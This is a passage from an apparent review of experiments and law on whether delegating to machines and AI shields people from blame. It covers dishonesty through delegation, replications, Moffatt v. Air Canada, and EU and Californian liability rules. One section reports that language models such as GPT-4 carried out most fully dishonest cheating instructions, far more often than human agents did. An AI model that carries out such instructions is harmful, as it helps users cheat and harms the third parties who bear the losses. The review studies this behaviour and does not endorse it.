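Kirchkamp and Strobel's own experiment avoids self-selection because the experimenters decided who shared a decision with a machine. They tested 399 people, mostly students, in a laboratory in Jena in 2016. A dictator chose between an equal split, worth €10 to each player, and an unequal one, worth €12 to the dictator and €2 to the recipient. Some dictators decided alone. Others shared the decision with a second dictator, and the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it. For a third group, a computer chose in place of the second dictator, who still received the money.

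The design builds on an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, who coined the term "moral wiggle room". They found that 26 percent of dictators chose the selfish option when deciding alone, but 65 percent did when it took effect only if two dictators both chose it. Either dictator could prevent the unfair result, but each could tell herself that the other might do so.

Kirchkamp and Strobel expected a computer to be a worse excuse than a person, because it has no free will or feelings and so cannot really share the responsibility. After choosing, and before learning the result, dictators rated their own responsibility and guilt from 0 to 100:

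| Comparison | Difference in responsibility for the outcome | Difference in guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, minus shared with a person | 14.1 (7.6 to 20.5) | 5.0 (−6.1 to 16.1) |
| Shared with a computer, minus shared with a person | −2.4 (−8.9 to 4.2) | 0.9 (−10.4 to 12.2) |

Dictators felt about as responsible when they decided with a computer as when they decided with another person, and guilt did not clearly differ between any of the groups. Selfish choices were most common when two people decided, less common when a person decided with a computer, and least common when one person decided alone, but these differences could also be due to chance.

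Kirchkamp and Strobel summarise this as no effect of the treatment on responsibility or guilt, which is right for the comparison between the computer and the human partner. Compared with deciding alone, however, sharing the decision reduced felt responsibility by 14 points with a person and, from the same figures, about 16 with a computer. This reduction did not come with clearly less guilt or more selfishness. The experiment is small, with about 60 deciding dictators in each group, and the interval for guilt includes differences of 10 points in either direction. Dictators who chose the fair split had to imagine how guilty they would feel, which probably made the ratings noisier.

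Participants in Jena knew that the computer would choose the selfish option as often as earlier human dictators had, so they had little room for self-deception. The Karlsruhe donors knew nothing about their AI and could believe what suited them. That difference may explain why a machine was especially attractive in Karlsruhe but not in Jena, although no study has yet varied only what participants know about the machine.

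Restricting a person's options is another way to give a machine more of the decision. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants supervised an autonomous drone through ten critical situations. An AI system offered them all six possible responses, or only four, two or one. Participants with fewer options did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible.

### Kinder to themselves than to others

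Someone who has already caused harm with a machine may also use it as an excuse afterwards. Dong and Bocian (2024) tested this in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, with three studies of 1,259 people in total. In the first, 391 Americans imagined that either they or a stranger called Alex had put a Tesla into an "Assertive" driving mode, and that the car had then hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 (a lot of blame) to 50 (a lot of praise), the average rating was −32.6 for themselves and −36.0 for Alex. They also rated the car as having more of a mind when they owned it (3.9 out of 7) than when Alex did (3.5).

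The leniency amounts to about a sixth of a standard deviation. Dong and Bocian argue that people excuse themselves by assigning more responsibility to the car, but their statistical test of that link is unconvincing. If the car's apparent mind explained the leniency, adjusting for it should have reduced the gap between judgments of oneself and of a stranger. Instead, the estimated gap grew, and it lost statistical significance only because the estimate became far less precise. The second study is a better test because it varied the AI's responsibility directly, and its results supported the explanation.

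People often judge themselves more kindly than they judge others even when no machine is involved, so this bias alone is not evidence that machines give people a moral excuse. Nyilasy and colleagues' bank studies, which included a human partner for comparison, suggest that an AI may be a useful excuse, but a less useful one than a colleague.

### Cheating through a vague goal

A delegator can also protect her self-image by not saying exactly what she wants. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die-rolling task. Participants watched ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The true total was 35, so a participant who reported ten sixes would gain 25 cents by lying.

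These experiments measured dishonesty, not blame. Nobody judged the participants, and the money they gained by cheating came from the research budget. The results are relevant to moral cover because they show what people will get a machine to do when they don't have to ask for it explicitly.

In the first study, 597 Americans reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a two. Some picked one of three sets of example data to train the machine, and some turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The figure was about 75 percent with rules, 50 percent with training data, and 15 percent with the dial. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same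 figures.

The researchers attribute the drop to plausible deniability. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the work, Zoe Rahwan compares the dial to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and then looking the other way.

Part of the drop in honesty may come from how the researchers measured it. Only one of the dial's seven settings was honest, so people who turned it at random would count as honest 14 percent of the time, almost exactly the share the researchers found. One of the three training sets was honest, so random choice there would give 33 percent. People probably did not choose at random, and the main results held when the researchers used the total reported instead. But six dishonest settings make it very easy to cheat a little, and the 85 percent counted as cheating include people who moved the dial one notch from the honest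 setting.

The dial results are also weak evidence that people treat machines differently from other people, because participants could not give a human the same vague instruction. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a language model, they did not ask the model for significantly more cheating (p = 0.12). In a similar experiment on tax, with the money going to the Red Cross, they told the model to declare 82.9 percent of their income and the person 85.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference.

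People seem to take advantage of moral wiggle room when they find it more than they look for it. About half of participants delegated whichever method they were offered, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so with the vaguer methods, training data and a dial. After trying everything, 74 percent said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

A machine may still help a dishonest delegator because it is less likely to refuse. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that human agents carried out 42 percent of fully dishonest instructions in the die-rolling task, while GPT-4 carried out 93 percent. In the tax task, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also complied far more often than people did. These systems date from 2024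 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

### Does it help to explain the machine?

If people cheat through a machine because they can avoid knowing what it will do, showing them what it will do should stop the cheating. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested this on 788 people with the same dial in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (2025). Half could see a table showing exactly which numbers the algorithm would report at each setting, and their total. The researchers also changed the labels for half of the participants, from "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating".

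The table made no significant difference to the settings participants chose. On a scale from 1 (fully honest) to 7 (maximum cheating), the average was 4.28 with it and 4.09 without it (p = 0.29). Participants did use the table. They tried about 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 among those without it, and predicted their earnings more accurately. The moral labels had a much larger effect, lowering the average from 4.80 with neutral labels to 3.56. The most common choice was maximum cheating with the neutral labels (31 percent) and complete honesty with the moral labels (30 percent), although 20 percent of those who saw the moral labels still chose to "maximize cheating".

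The wiggle room came from having a respectable description of what the algorithm would do, not from ignorance of it, since participants cheated just as much when they knew. "Maximize profit" is an ordinary goal in a paid task, and participants rated a high setting as more morally permissible under that label. The moral labels may also have worked by hinting at what the researchers hoped to see. An organisation is also unlikely to label its own software "cheating".

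The results do not show that delegation relieves guilt. Participants reported little guilt in any condition, but everyone had to use the algorithm, so there was no comparison group of people who reported their own rolls. The algorithm may have removed the guilt, or 25 pence may have been too little to feel very guilty about. Köbis and colleagues also asked about moral emotions in all four of their main studies and found no clear pattern.

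In the layoffs example, the manager could tell the program to keep the most productive staff without ever writing a rule that penalises sick leave. The dial experiments suggest that she would accept the resulting list more readily than she would write that rule. They also suggest that a technical explanation of how the program scores attendance might not change her mind, and that a column headed "absent because of illness" might be more likely to. But the people in these experiments were cheating a university out of pennies, and a manager who has met the ten people on the list may find it harder to ignore the harm to them.

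## How large are the effects, and do they replicate?

Both effect sizes and replications provide stronger evidence that people escape blame by delegating to humans than by delegating to machines. The experiments on moral cover report their results in francs, points, percentages and rating scales, and effect sizes make these results comparable. In replications, researchers repeat an experiment with new participants to check whether the original result was a fluke.

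### Putting the results on one scale

Cohen's d usually compares two separate groups. In Feier and colleagues' puzzle experiment, each evaluator judged both the student who delegated and the student who did not, so the paired version of d divides the average difference by how much that difference varied between evaluators. It equals the t-value divided by the square root of the number of evaluators:

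- machine delegate fails: 2.08 / √73 = 0.24
- human delegate fails: 0.59 / √76 = 0.07

The paired effect size tends to be larger because each evaluator serves as her own comparison. Dividing the same gain of 4.43 units by the spread of the rewards, about 25.5 units, gives 0.17, which is fairer to compare with results from an experiment with separate groups.

Hüholt and Szech counted how many people delegated, which calls for a measure designed for percentages. Cohen's h stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where a given gap matters more than it does in the middle:

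*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

In their first experiment, 17 percent delegated to the AI and 6.75 percent to a person, giving a Cohen's h of 0.850 − 0.526 = 0.32. In their second, the figures were 27.8 and 18.32 percent, giving an h of 1.111 − 0.885 = 0.23. The usual benchmarks for small (0.2) and medium (0.5) effects also apply to h.

In Bartling and Fischbacher's Zurich game, 29 of 71 receivers took all seven points from a dictator who chose the unfair split herself, 19 punished nobody, and the average was 4.27 points. Whatever the other 23 did, the standard deviation must be between about 2.8 and 3.2 points. Receivers took an average of 2.96 fewer points from a dictator who delegated to a person, a difference of about one standard deviation. They took 1.66 fewer points when she delegated to a die, which is between 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations if the answers were similarly spread.

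In the table below, an effect is positive if it went the way the comparison describes and negative if it went the other way. We calculated the intervals from the published averages, p-values and group sizes, assuming equal groups where an experiment had separate groups.

| Study | Comparison | Sample | Real stakes | Preregistered | Effect size (95% interval) | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
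| Bartling and Fischbacher | Receivers punish a dictator less if a person makes the unfair choice for her | 71 | Yes | No | d ≈ 1.0 (no interval without the individual answers) | Same direction in a rerun, but about a third as many points |
| Feier and colleagues | Evaluators are kinder if a machine fails than if the student fails herself | 73 | Yes | No | 0.24 (0.01 to 0.48) | The researchers called for one |
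| Feier and colleagues | Evaluators are kinder if a human delegate fails than if the student fails herself | 76 | Yes | No | 0.07 (−0.16 to 0.29) | The researchers called for one |
| Feier and colleagues | Delegating to a machine protects the student more than delegating to a person | 149 | Yes | No | 0.21 (−0.11 to 0.53) | Larger experiment on advice found no gap |
| Leib and colleagues | Evaluators punish selfishness less after AI advice than after human advice | 633 | Yes | Yes | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.08) | Ozer and colleagues also found no gap between advisors |
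| Bigman and colleagues | Discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage than discrimination by a person | 770 and 1,503 | No | Unclear | 0.42 (0.28 to 0.56) and 0.26 (0.16 to 0.36) | Same direction in the team's other studies, mixed elsewhere |
| Bigman and colleagues | A company that used an algorithm ends up with less outrage | 458 | No | Unclear | −0.14 (−0.32 to 0.05) | Another study by the team found a small benefit |
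| Nyilasy and colleagues | An employee gets a larger share of responsibility if her partner is an AI | 1,801 in four studies | No | No | 0.24 to 0.71 in six comparisons | Same direction in all four studies |
| Hüholt and Szech | People hand a moral choice to an AI more often than to a person | 800 and more than 4,200 | Yes, but only for half of the larger sample | Yes, for the first experiment | h = 0.32 (0.19 to 0.46) and 0.23 (0.17 to 0.29) | Same direction in the second experiment and a further sample |

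The largest effect in the table comes from a human delegate. Two rows compare how well machines and humans protect the person who delegates to them. One estimates the machine's advantage at 0.21, with an interval that includes zero. The other estimates it at zero, with an interval narrow enough to rule out even a small advantage. Machines have clearer effects on how people judge the machine and on how willingly they delegate, but neither outcome measures protection for the delegator.

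Even the clearer effects are modest. A d of 0.26 means that if one person read about a biased algorithm and another about a biased recruiter, the one who read about the recruiter would be angrier about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

### Replications with human delegates

In Argenton and colleagues' American replication of the Zurich punishment game, delegating to a person again reduced the dictator's punishment, but by about half rather than 70 percent. Punishment was also milder overall, so delegating reduced it by only 0.96 points, compared with 2.96 in Zurich.

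Delegating a decision also makes harm less direct, and researchers have replicated the finding that people judge indirect harm less harshly. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated part of a 2002 study by Royzman and Baron. In one story, an official wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver. He can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. In the other story, a zookeeper can save most of his animals by poisoning the species that carry a parasite, or by poisoning the parasite with something that will also kill those species. Participants said which option was morally worse, or that the two were equal.

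The original effect was 0.70 (0.40 to 0.99). It was about two-thirds as large in the replications, with overall estimates of 0.46 among 46 students in Hong Kong and 0.47 among 314 Americans online. The Americans' preference was weaker in the individual stories, at 0.24 for the liver story and 0.36 for the zoo story.

Differences in method may explain part of the drop. The original figure combined eight stories, while the replications used the only two that the 2002 article described in full. Averaging each person's answers over more stories reduces noise, which makes d larger even if people's opinions are the same. The Hong Kong students were also taking a course on biases in judgement, which may have made them warier. In both studies, participants saw the direct and indirect options side by side, whereas an onlooker usually hears about only one.

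*Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation* (Kraus, 2026) examines a related game from Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2015). Three decision-makers vote in turn on how to divide 30 points among six people. They can give everyone 5 points, or keep 9 each and leave the three recipients with 1 each. The majority wins, and the recipients can then pay to punish the decision-makers. In the 2015 experiment, recipients deducted the most points from the pivotal voter, whose vote decided the outcome. This fits Bartling and Fischbacher's idea that responsibility depends on how much someone's move raises the probability of harm.

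Kraus ran the game with 270 people in Hamburg, with some rules changed. One of the two splits was now a default, which counted as a voter's choice if she did nothing for 30 seconds. In half of the groups, the people with better school-leaving grades became the decision-makers. When the outcome was unfair, recipients took an average of 2.30 points from the first person to vote for it and 1.82 from the pivotal voter (p = 0.030), the reverse of the 2015 result.

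The reversal is uncertain. When Kraus put all the possible motives for punishment into one regression, being pivotal remained a clear predictor and going first became a weaker one. The Hamburg voters were also much fairer, with only 20 percent of groups ending with the unfair split, compared with 67 percent in 2015, so choosing it may have stood out more. Recipients responded to real votes instead of using the strategy method. With so many changes at once, it is unclear which mattered. Kraus had not preregistered the hypotheses. Kraus also cites a 2024 experiment by Bhatia and colleagues that did reproduce the 2015 result in larger groups.

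The extra punishment for the pivotal voter was about 0.51 points when the unfair split was the default and 0.95 when it was not (p = 0.012). This is relevant to software that makes recommendations, because a program whose list of dismissals takes effect unless the manager objects works much like a default. But the default did not reduce punishment for the person who voted for the unfair split first, and its effect largely disappeared once Kraus controlled for other motives.

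### Politicians and their contractors

*Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (2015) tested whether politicians escape blame when someone else runs a public service. In the experiment, 1,000 people judged English local politicians for badly maintained streets. Some read nothing about who managed the work. Others read that the politicians were involved, that a unit inside the government managed it, or that a private firm managed it under contract. Delegating to the internal unit reduced blame, but contracting with the private firm did not.

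Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross‐cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the West, Hong Kong and South Korea. They again found that politicians can reduce blame by delegating. Unlike in the original experiment, contracting out to a private firm also reduced blame. Blame-shifting was typically weaker in East Asia, as the researchers had expected.

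Lee and Kim (2024), in *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?*, found a similar benefit in an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Participants blamed public officials less for a failed service when a public-private partnership had provided it than when the government had done so alone. But a private contractor can take blame, answer questions and pay compensation, so this doesn't show that a politician would avoid as much blame by putting a computer program in charge of the streets.

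### Replications with machines

A second study supports Bigman and colleagues' finding that biased algorithms cause less outrage. In *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that people reacted less strongly to unethical decisions by an AI than to those by a person. They attribute this to people seeing less agency and less capacity for experience in the AI. But Meier and colleagues found no such gap. The type of wrong may explain the difference, since discrimination implies a prejudice that people may doubt a machine can have.

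Malle and colleagues' finding about sacrificial dilemmas, that people want a robot to sacrifice one person to save four, has a more mixed record. Their team found related patterns in later studies. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* contrasts these with an experiment by Komatsu and colleagues in which neither the type of agent nor its choice affected how wrong people judged the choice to be. In an experiment with 236 students, described in PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, participants blamed the AI more than the human whichever choice it made, and on average they blamed action and inaction equally. These experiments used different participants and stories, so they are weaker tests than exact repetitions, but they do suggest that the result depends on details.

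*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) tested whether judgements of machines differ between countries. In the study's story, a general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, and the pilot instead bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either an experienced human or an AI system able to make its own decisions. Participants in the United States, Japan and Germany rated, from 1 to 7, how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

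| Country | Participants | AI pilot less responsible than human pilot (d) | General more responsible with AI pilot (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 (0.22 to 1.02) | 0.58 (0.19 to 0.97) |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 (0.36 to 1.24) | 0.70 (0.27 to 1.13) |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 (0.83 to 1.61) | 0.73 (0.36 to 1.10) |

In all three countries, people held the general more responsible when he had sent an AI than when he had sent a human. The average for the general and pilot together did not differ significantly between the two cases, so the responsibility that people did not assign to the AI seems to have shifted to the general. If the AI had given him moral cover, people would have held him less responsible.

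Kneer and Christen nonetheless say that one of their results is consistent with Feier and colleagues' finding that people escape punishment by delegating to machines. In that result, participants held a general who sent an AI less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. This shows that participants judged giving the order less blameworthy than committing the crime. Testing whether an AI shields a general better than a human subordinate would requires comparing the general who sent an AI with one who sent a human pilot, and participants held the general who sent the AI more responsible.

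The consistency across countries is encouraging, but the samples were small and all three countries are rich, industrialised democracies. Kneer and Christen recruited 398 people and excluded 91, mostly for failing checks on attention, speed or language. They used only one story, in which the pilot committed a deliberate war crime. People may judge a general quite differently if the AI makes an unintentional mistake.

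### What the meta-analysis covers

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. The broadest one on reactions to machines is by Zhou and colleagues. Twelve of its studies measured how responsible people held their partner for an outcome, and on average people held a machine less responsible than a human (Hedges' g = 0.51, interval 0.30 to 0.72). Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

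This result is about blame on the machine, so it cannot show whether the person who used it escapes blame. No meta-analysis seems to have combined results on the delegator. Zhou and colleagues also included only studies in which participants interacted with the partner or imagined doing so. They left out studies of onlookers, which make up much of the evidence on biased algorithms and sacrificial dilemmas.

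The results also varied across the 12 studies, and about 82 percent of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The average of 0.51 therefore covers situations in which the effect may be large, small or absent. In the nine online studies, where participants imagined the interaction, the gap was 0.63. In the three laboratory studies, where they actually interacted with the partner, it was 0.19, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.59. Because realism and setting varied together, their effects cannot be separated.

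### Small samples and publication bias

Small studies can exaggerate effects even when done properly. With 73 evaluators, a paired difference is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.23 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.10, most experiments of that size would produce no significant result, and any significant estimate would be more than twice the true effect. Journals that prefer significant results would then publish mainly the exaggerated estimates. Feier and colleagues' estimate of 0.24 is just above the threshold. It could still be right, but an exact repetition would probably produce a smaller effect.

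Several findings that researchers tested in both small and large samples show the expected pattern:

| Finding | Smaller sample | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect harm seems less wrong than direct harm (d) | 0.70 (54 people) | 0.24 and 0.36 (314 people) |
| Discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage (d) | 0.80 (122 people) | 0.26 (1,503 people) |
| A driver gets more blame than her car when both err (points out of 100) | 10.7 (375 people) | 2.6 (2,000 people) |
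| People prefer an AI to a person for a real donation choice (h) | 0.32 (800 people) | 0.33 (more than 2,000 people) |

The preference for delegating to an AI is the exception, and it is also the finding that one team tested in a preregistered experiment and then in a large second one.

Zhou and colleagues tested for publication bias by checking whether small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and found little sign of it. With only 12 studies of responsibility, this test can miss a good deal of bias. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) pooled its own three studies of blame for an AI system, the system's designer and its user. Pooling makes the average more precise, but it cannot correct a flaw that all three studies share, such as an unrepresentative story.

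Kraus's review of replication in economics and psychology gives some idea of how well these findings might replicate. When researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, they found much weaker support for the original results. Laboratory experiments in economics did better, so the paid games may replicate better than the vignettes. But researchers had tried to replicate only about 4 percent of the experimental studies in the 150 leading economics journals, and nearly half of those attempts succeeded.

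### Hypothetical cases

Most of the evidence on blaming machines comes from stories, and Zhou and colleagues' figures suggest that stories exaggerate how much less responsibility people assign to machines than to humans. Stories could also understate an effect. In Hüholt and Szech's second experiment, the effect size (h) was 0.33 when the donation was real and 0.12 when it was hypothetical. The overall figure of 0.23 averages these two results, and the real-donation figure is almost identical to the first experiment's.

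A plausible reason is that people making a hypothetical choice have little responsibility to escape, while onlookers can condemn an invented company as easily as a real one. If so, surveys may poorly predict how often managers would use a program for an unpleasant decision. They may better predict public reactions, but people who say they are outraged do not always pay to punish.

### From algorithms to language models

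Feier and colleagues ran their sessions in early 2019. Their algorithm was a chart of past errors, and students never interacted with it. Modern language models hold conversations, explain their choices and can refuse a request, so findings about the older kind of algorithm may not apply to them.

Feier and colleagues predicted that a more humanlike machine could strongly change the results, partly because people are more willing to find guilt in something that seems to work the way they do. Joo's finding that humanlike AI draws blame away from people supports this. If so, language models would shield people from blame more than a plain algorithm would. But Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that customers reacted more harshly to a brand when its faulty algorithm seemed humanlike, so the company may also be blamed more.

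How people interact with a machine may matter as much as how humanlike it is. In Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis, people saw far less agency in a machine than in a person when they met face to face (g = 1.25). When they communicated through a computer, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant (g = 0.37). Most people use language models through a screen, where a human colleague's messages look much the same. Experiments with physical robots may therefore overstate how differently people would judge a language model and a person.

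How people treat a model also depends on how it behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played ten rounds of a cooperation game with a new partner each time, after exchanging messages. They knew whether the partner was a human or a language model. They cooperated with models designed to be fair as often as with other people, but less often with models that were selfish or that always cooperated. Earlier research had found that people cooperate less with machines in general, which did not fully carry over to these models. However, the harmful decisions in blame experiments look more like the behaviour of the selfish models, with which people still cooperated less.

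A model's ability to refuse could change how observers divide responsibility. A die cannot refuse to produce an unfair split, and the Zurich receivers punished dictators more for rolling a die than for using a person. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, human agents often refused to cheat even though they earned more by complying, while the language models mostly obeyed. If observers come to expect models to refuse harmful requests, they may treat an obedient model more like a guilty human delegate and blame the person who gave the order less. If they expect obedience, the model is closer to a tool and the blame should fall on the order.

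So far, most of the direct evidence on language models comes from Leib and colleagues' experiment, which studied advice, not delegation. Repeating the puzzle experiment with a language model as the delegate and about 350 people per group instead of 75 would test whether the 2019 result was real and whether it applies to newer machines.

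## Do organisations gain from using AI as moral cover?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people would rather delegate a moral choice to a machine or to another person. Whatever individuals prefer, an organisation that delegates to a machine gains only if the benefit of avoiding blame outweighs the loss of credit and goodwill and any legal trouble that results.

### Weighing blame against its costs

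Let *p* be the chance that a decision causes harm, and *B* the blame that the delegator avoids if a machine made the decision. On grounds of blame alone, delegating to the machine pays when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C* + *D* + *L*

*C* is the credit she loses when the decision turns out well, *D* is the loss from the public's dislike of machine decisions whatever the result, and *L* is any added legal cost. A company may also save wages or decide more accurately by automating, but those gains don't come from moral cover.

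In the puzzle experiment by Feier and colleagues, which used real money, students got 42 percent of the puzzles wrong, so *p* is 0.42. Delegating to the machine raised the reward after a failure by 4.43 units, which is *B*. The product of *p* and *B* is about 1.9 units, or 19 cents, compared with average pay of €13.50. The experiment involved no courts, so *L* was zero. The rewards already reflect any dislike the evaluators felt for the machine, and delegating did not lower rewards after successes.

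Those 19 cents are the gain over doing the work oneself. An organisation that could also hand the decision to a consultant needs to know what the machine adds to that, which depends on the gap between the two delegates:

| Machine's advantage over a human delegate after a failure | Gain per decision at a 42% failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8.8 units (top of the 95% interval in the puzzle experiment) | 37 cents |
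| 3.46 units (best estimate) | 15 cents |
| 0 (no gap, as in the experiment on AI and human advice) | 0 |
| −1.9 units (bottom of the interval) | −8 cents |

The advice experiment was much larger and found a gap of almost exactly zero, so zero is a better guess than 15 cents. The last row describes a delegator who gets more blame for using a machine than for using a person. Nyilasy and colleagues' bank employees were in roughly that position, since observers gave them a larger share of the responsibility when their partner was an AI. Nobody can convert those ratings into cents, but if they carry over to punishment, an organisation that uses AI is punished more each time something goes wrong.

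The formula also shows that moral cover is worth little to an organisation whose decisions usually turn out well. If *D* and *L* are zero, then at a failure rate of 42 percent the students could have lost up to 3.2 units of credit per success before delegating left them worse off. If only one decision in a hundred went wrong, a loss of 0.045 units per success, less than half a cent, would have cancelled the gain. Real losses of credit are probably bigger. Argenton and colleagues' dictators lost about a third of their credit when they delegated a fair choice, and Bigman and colleagues' participants also gave less praise to a company that used an algorithm.

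Moral cover is therefore most valuable when harm is certain. When a company dismisses people or refuses them loans, *p* is close to 1, so the company has little credit to lose.

Dislike of machine decisions can still cancel the gain. In Bigman and colleagues' study of biased hiring, using an algorithm at all raised outrage by 12.2 points and reduced outrage at the discrimination, once it came out, by only 7.8 points, so the company gained nothing even with *p* equal to 1.

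Victims may lose the most from moral cover, if it exists. Suppose the evaluators had rewarded successes equally whether the student or the machine solved the puzzle, but had still been more lenient after the machine's failures. A student could then have used a machine that failed 59 percent of the time and earned as much as she did by failing 42 percent of the time herself. The person waiting for the bonus would have missed out more often. However, the evaluators might have punished a student who knowingly chose a worse machine.

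### What an organisation faces outside the laboratory

Feier and colleagues arranged their sessions so that no two students interacted more than once. Evaluators could not ask a student why she had delegated, and they could take away at most €4. An organisation, by contrast, deals with the same customers, staff and regulators for years, and journalists and courts can demand an explanation. In the Zurich delegation game, receivers did not learn to punish delegators more over ten rounds, but they met new people in every round, so nobody could get a reputation for delegating to avoid blame.

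Courts can also reject the excuse outright. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It told him that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

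Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

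The ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada, which sent an employee to represent it, neither explained its argument nor produced the contract terms it relied on. A company with a good lawyer might have defended its own conduct by arguing that it had tested the chatbot carefully, and probably would not have blamed the chatbot.

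California has since enacted a similar rule. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule took effect on 1 January 2026. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell linked the bill to cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves.

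The rule still allows other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. The manager in the layoffs example could not tell a Californian court that the program did it, but she could still say that she had no way of knowing it ignored sick leave. The rule also doesn't change what jurors privately think. In Bigman and colleagues' Title VII study, men rated a company about 17 points less liable, on a 100-point scale, when an algorithm rather than a person had discriminated, even though no lawyer had argued that the algorithm was to blame.

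### The European rules and their gaps

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely. Companies cannot exclude this liability in a contract with the victim.

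These rules apply to manufacturers, which include any company that builds software for its own use, sells it under its own name or substantially modifies it. A company that only buys and uses a program is not a manufacturer, so the layoffs manager's employer would face this kind of liability only if it had built, rebranded or substantially modified the program.

The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover a lost job or a missed bonus. As a current example of this gap, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports JPMorgan Chase's warning in October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would have to bear any resulting losses themselves. Most of the harms in the paid experiments were losses of money, so the new rules would not have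 covered them.

Victims can still sue under national laws on negligence, contracts, discrimination or data protection, but they may have to work out what went wrong inside a program they cannot inspect. A separate directive on AI liability, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made such claims easier. In October 2026 the European Parliament argued about whether to bring it back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while the centre-right thinks the existing AI Act is enough. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) is an interview in which Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left. It also covers the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies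 that build and supply an AI system.

The legal term in the calculation, *L*, can therefore be positive, negative or zero. If a court treats a program's mistake exactly as it would treat an employee's, *L* is zero and the company neither gains nor loses legally by automating. Special duties for AI make *L* positive. It can be negative if victims give up because they cannot show how the program reached its decision. The company then benefits from the program's opacity, regardless of public opinion.

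### Employers that blame AI for layoffs

The field evidence on AI as an excuse mostly concerns job cuts. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) reported that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced layoffs, had linked more than 180,000 corporate job losses since May 2023 to AI, 112,000 of them in 2026. The newspaper called the evidence for the link patchy.

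Some economists think companies exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Fortune (2026) reports that the consultancy Oxford Economics suspects some firms of presenting layoffs as good news when the real cause is a problem such as past over-hiring. AI accounted for 55,000 announced job cuts in the United States in the first 11 months of 2025, only 4.5 percent of the total. Gimbel, of the Yale Budget Lab, says blaming AI lets a company avoid telling investors that it has struggled with tariffs, falling immigration and uncertain policy.

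Resume.org, which sells services to job seekers, surveyed 1,000 American hiring managers, according to People Managing People. Fifty-nine percent said they emphasised AI when announcing layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to financial trouble. Only 9 percent said AI had fully replaced any roles. "Stakeholders" could mean investors, customers or the remaining staff.

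This is evidence of an excuse, but not the one tested in the experiments. A company that says AI can now do the work is explaining why it decided to cut the jobs. To use AI as moral cover, it would have to say that a program made the decision, as Air Canada did with its chatbot. The intended audience also differs. An investor who hears that AI has replaced 500 people may see efficiency and reward the company, without having wanted to blame anyone.

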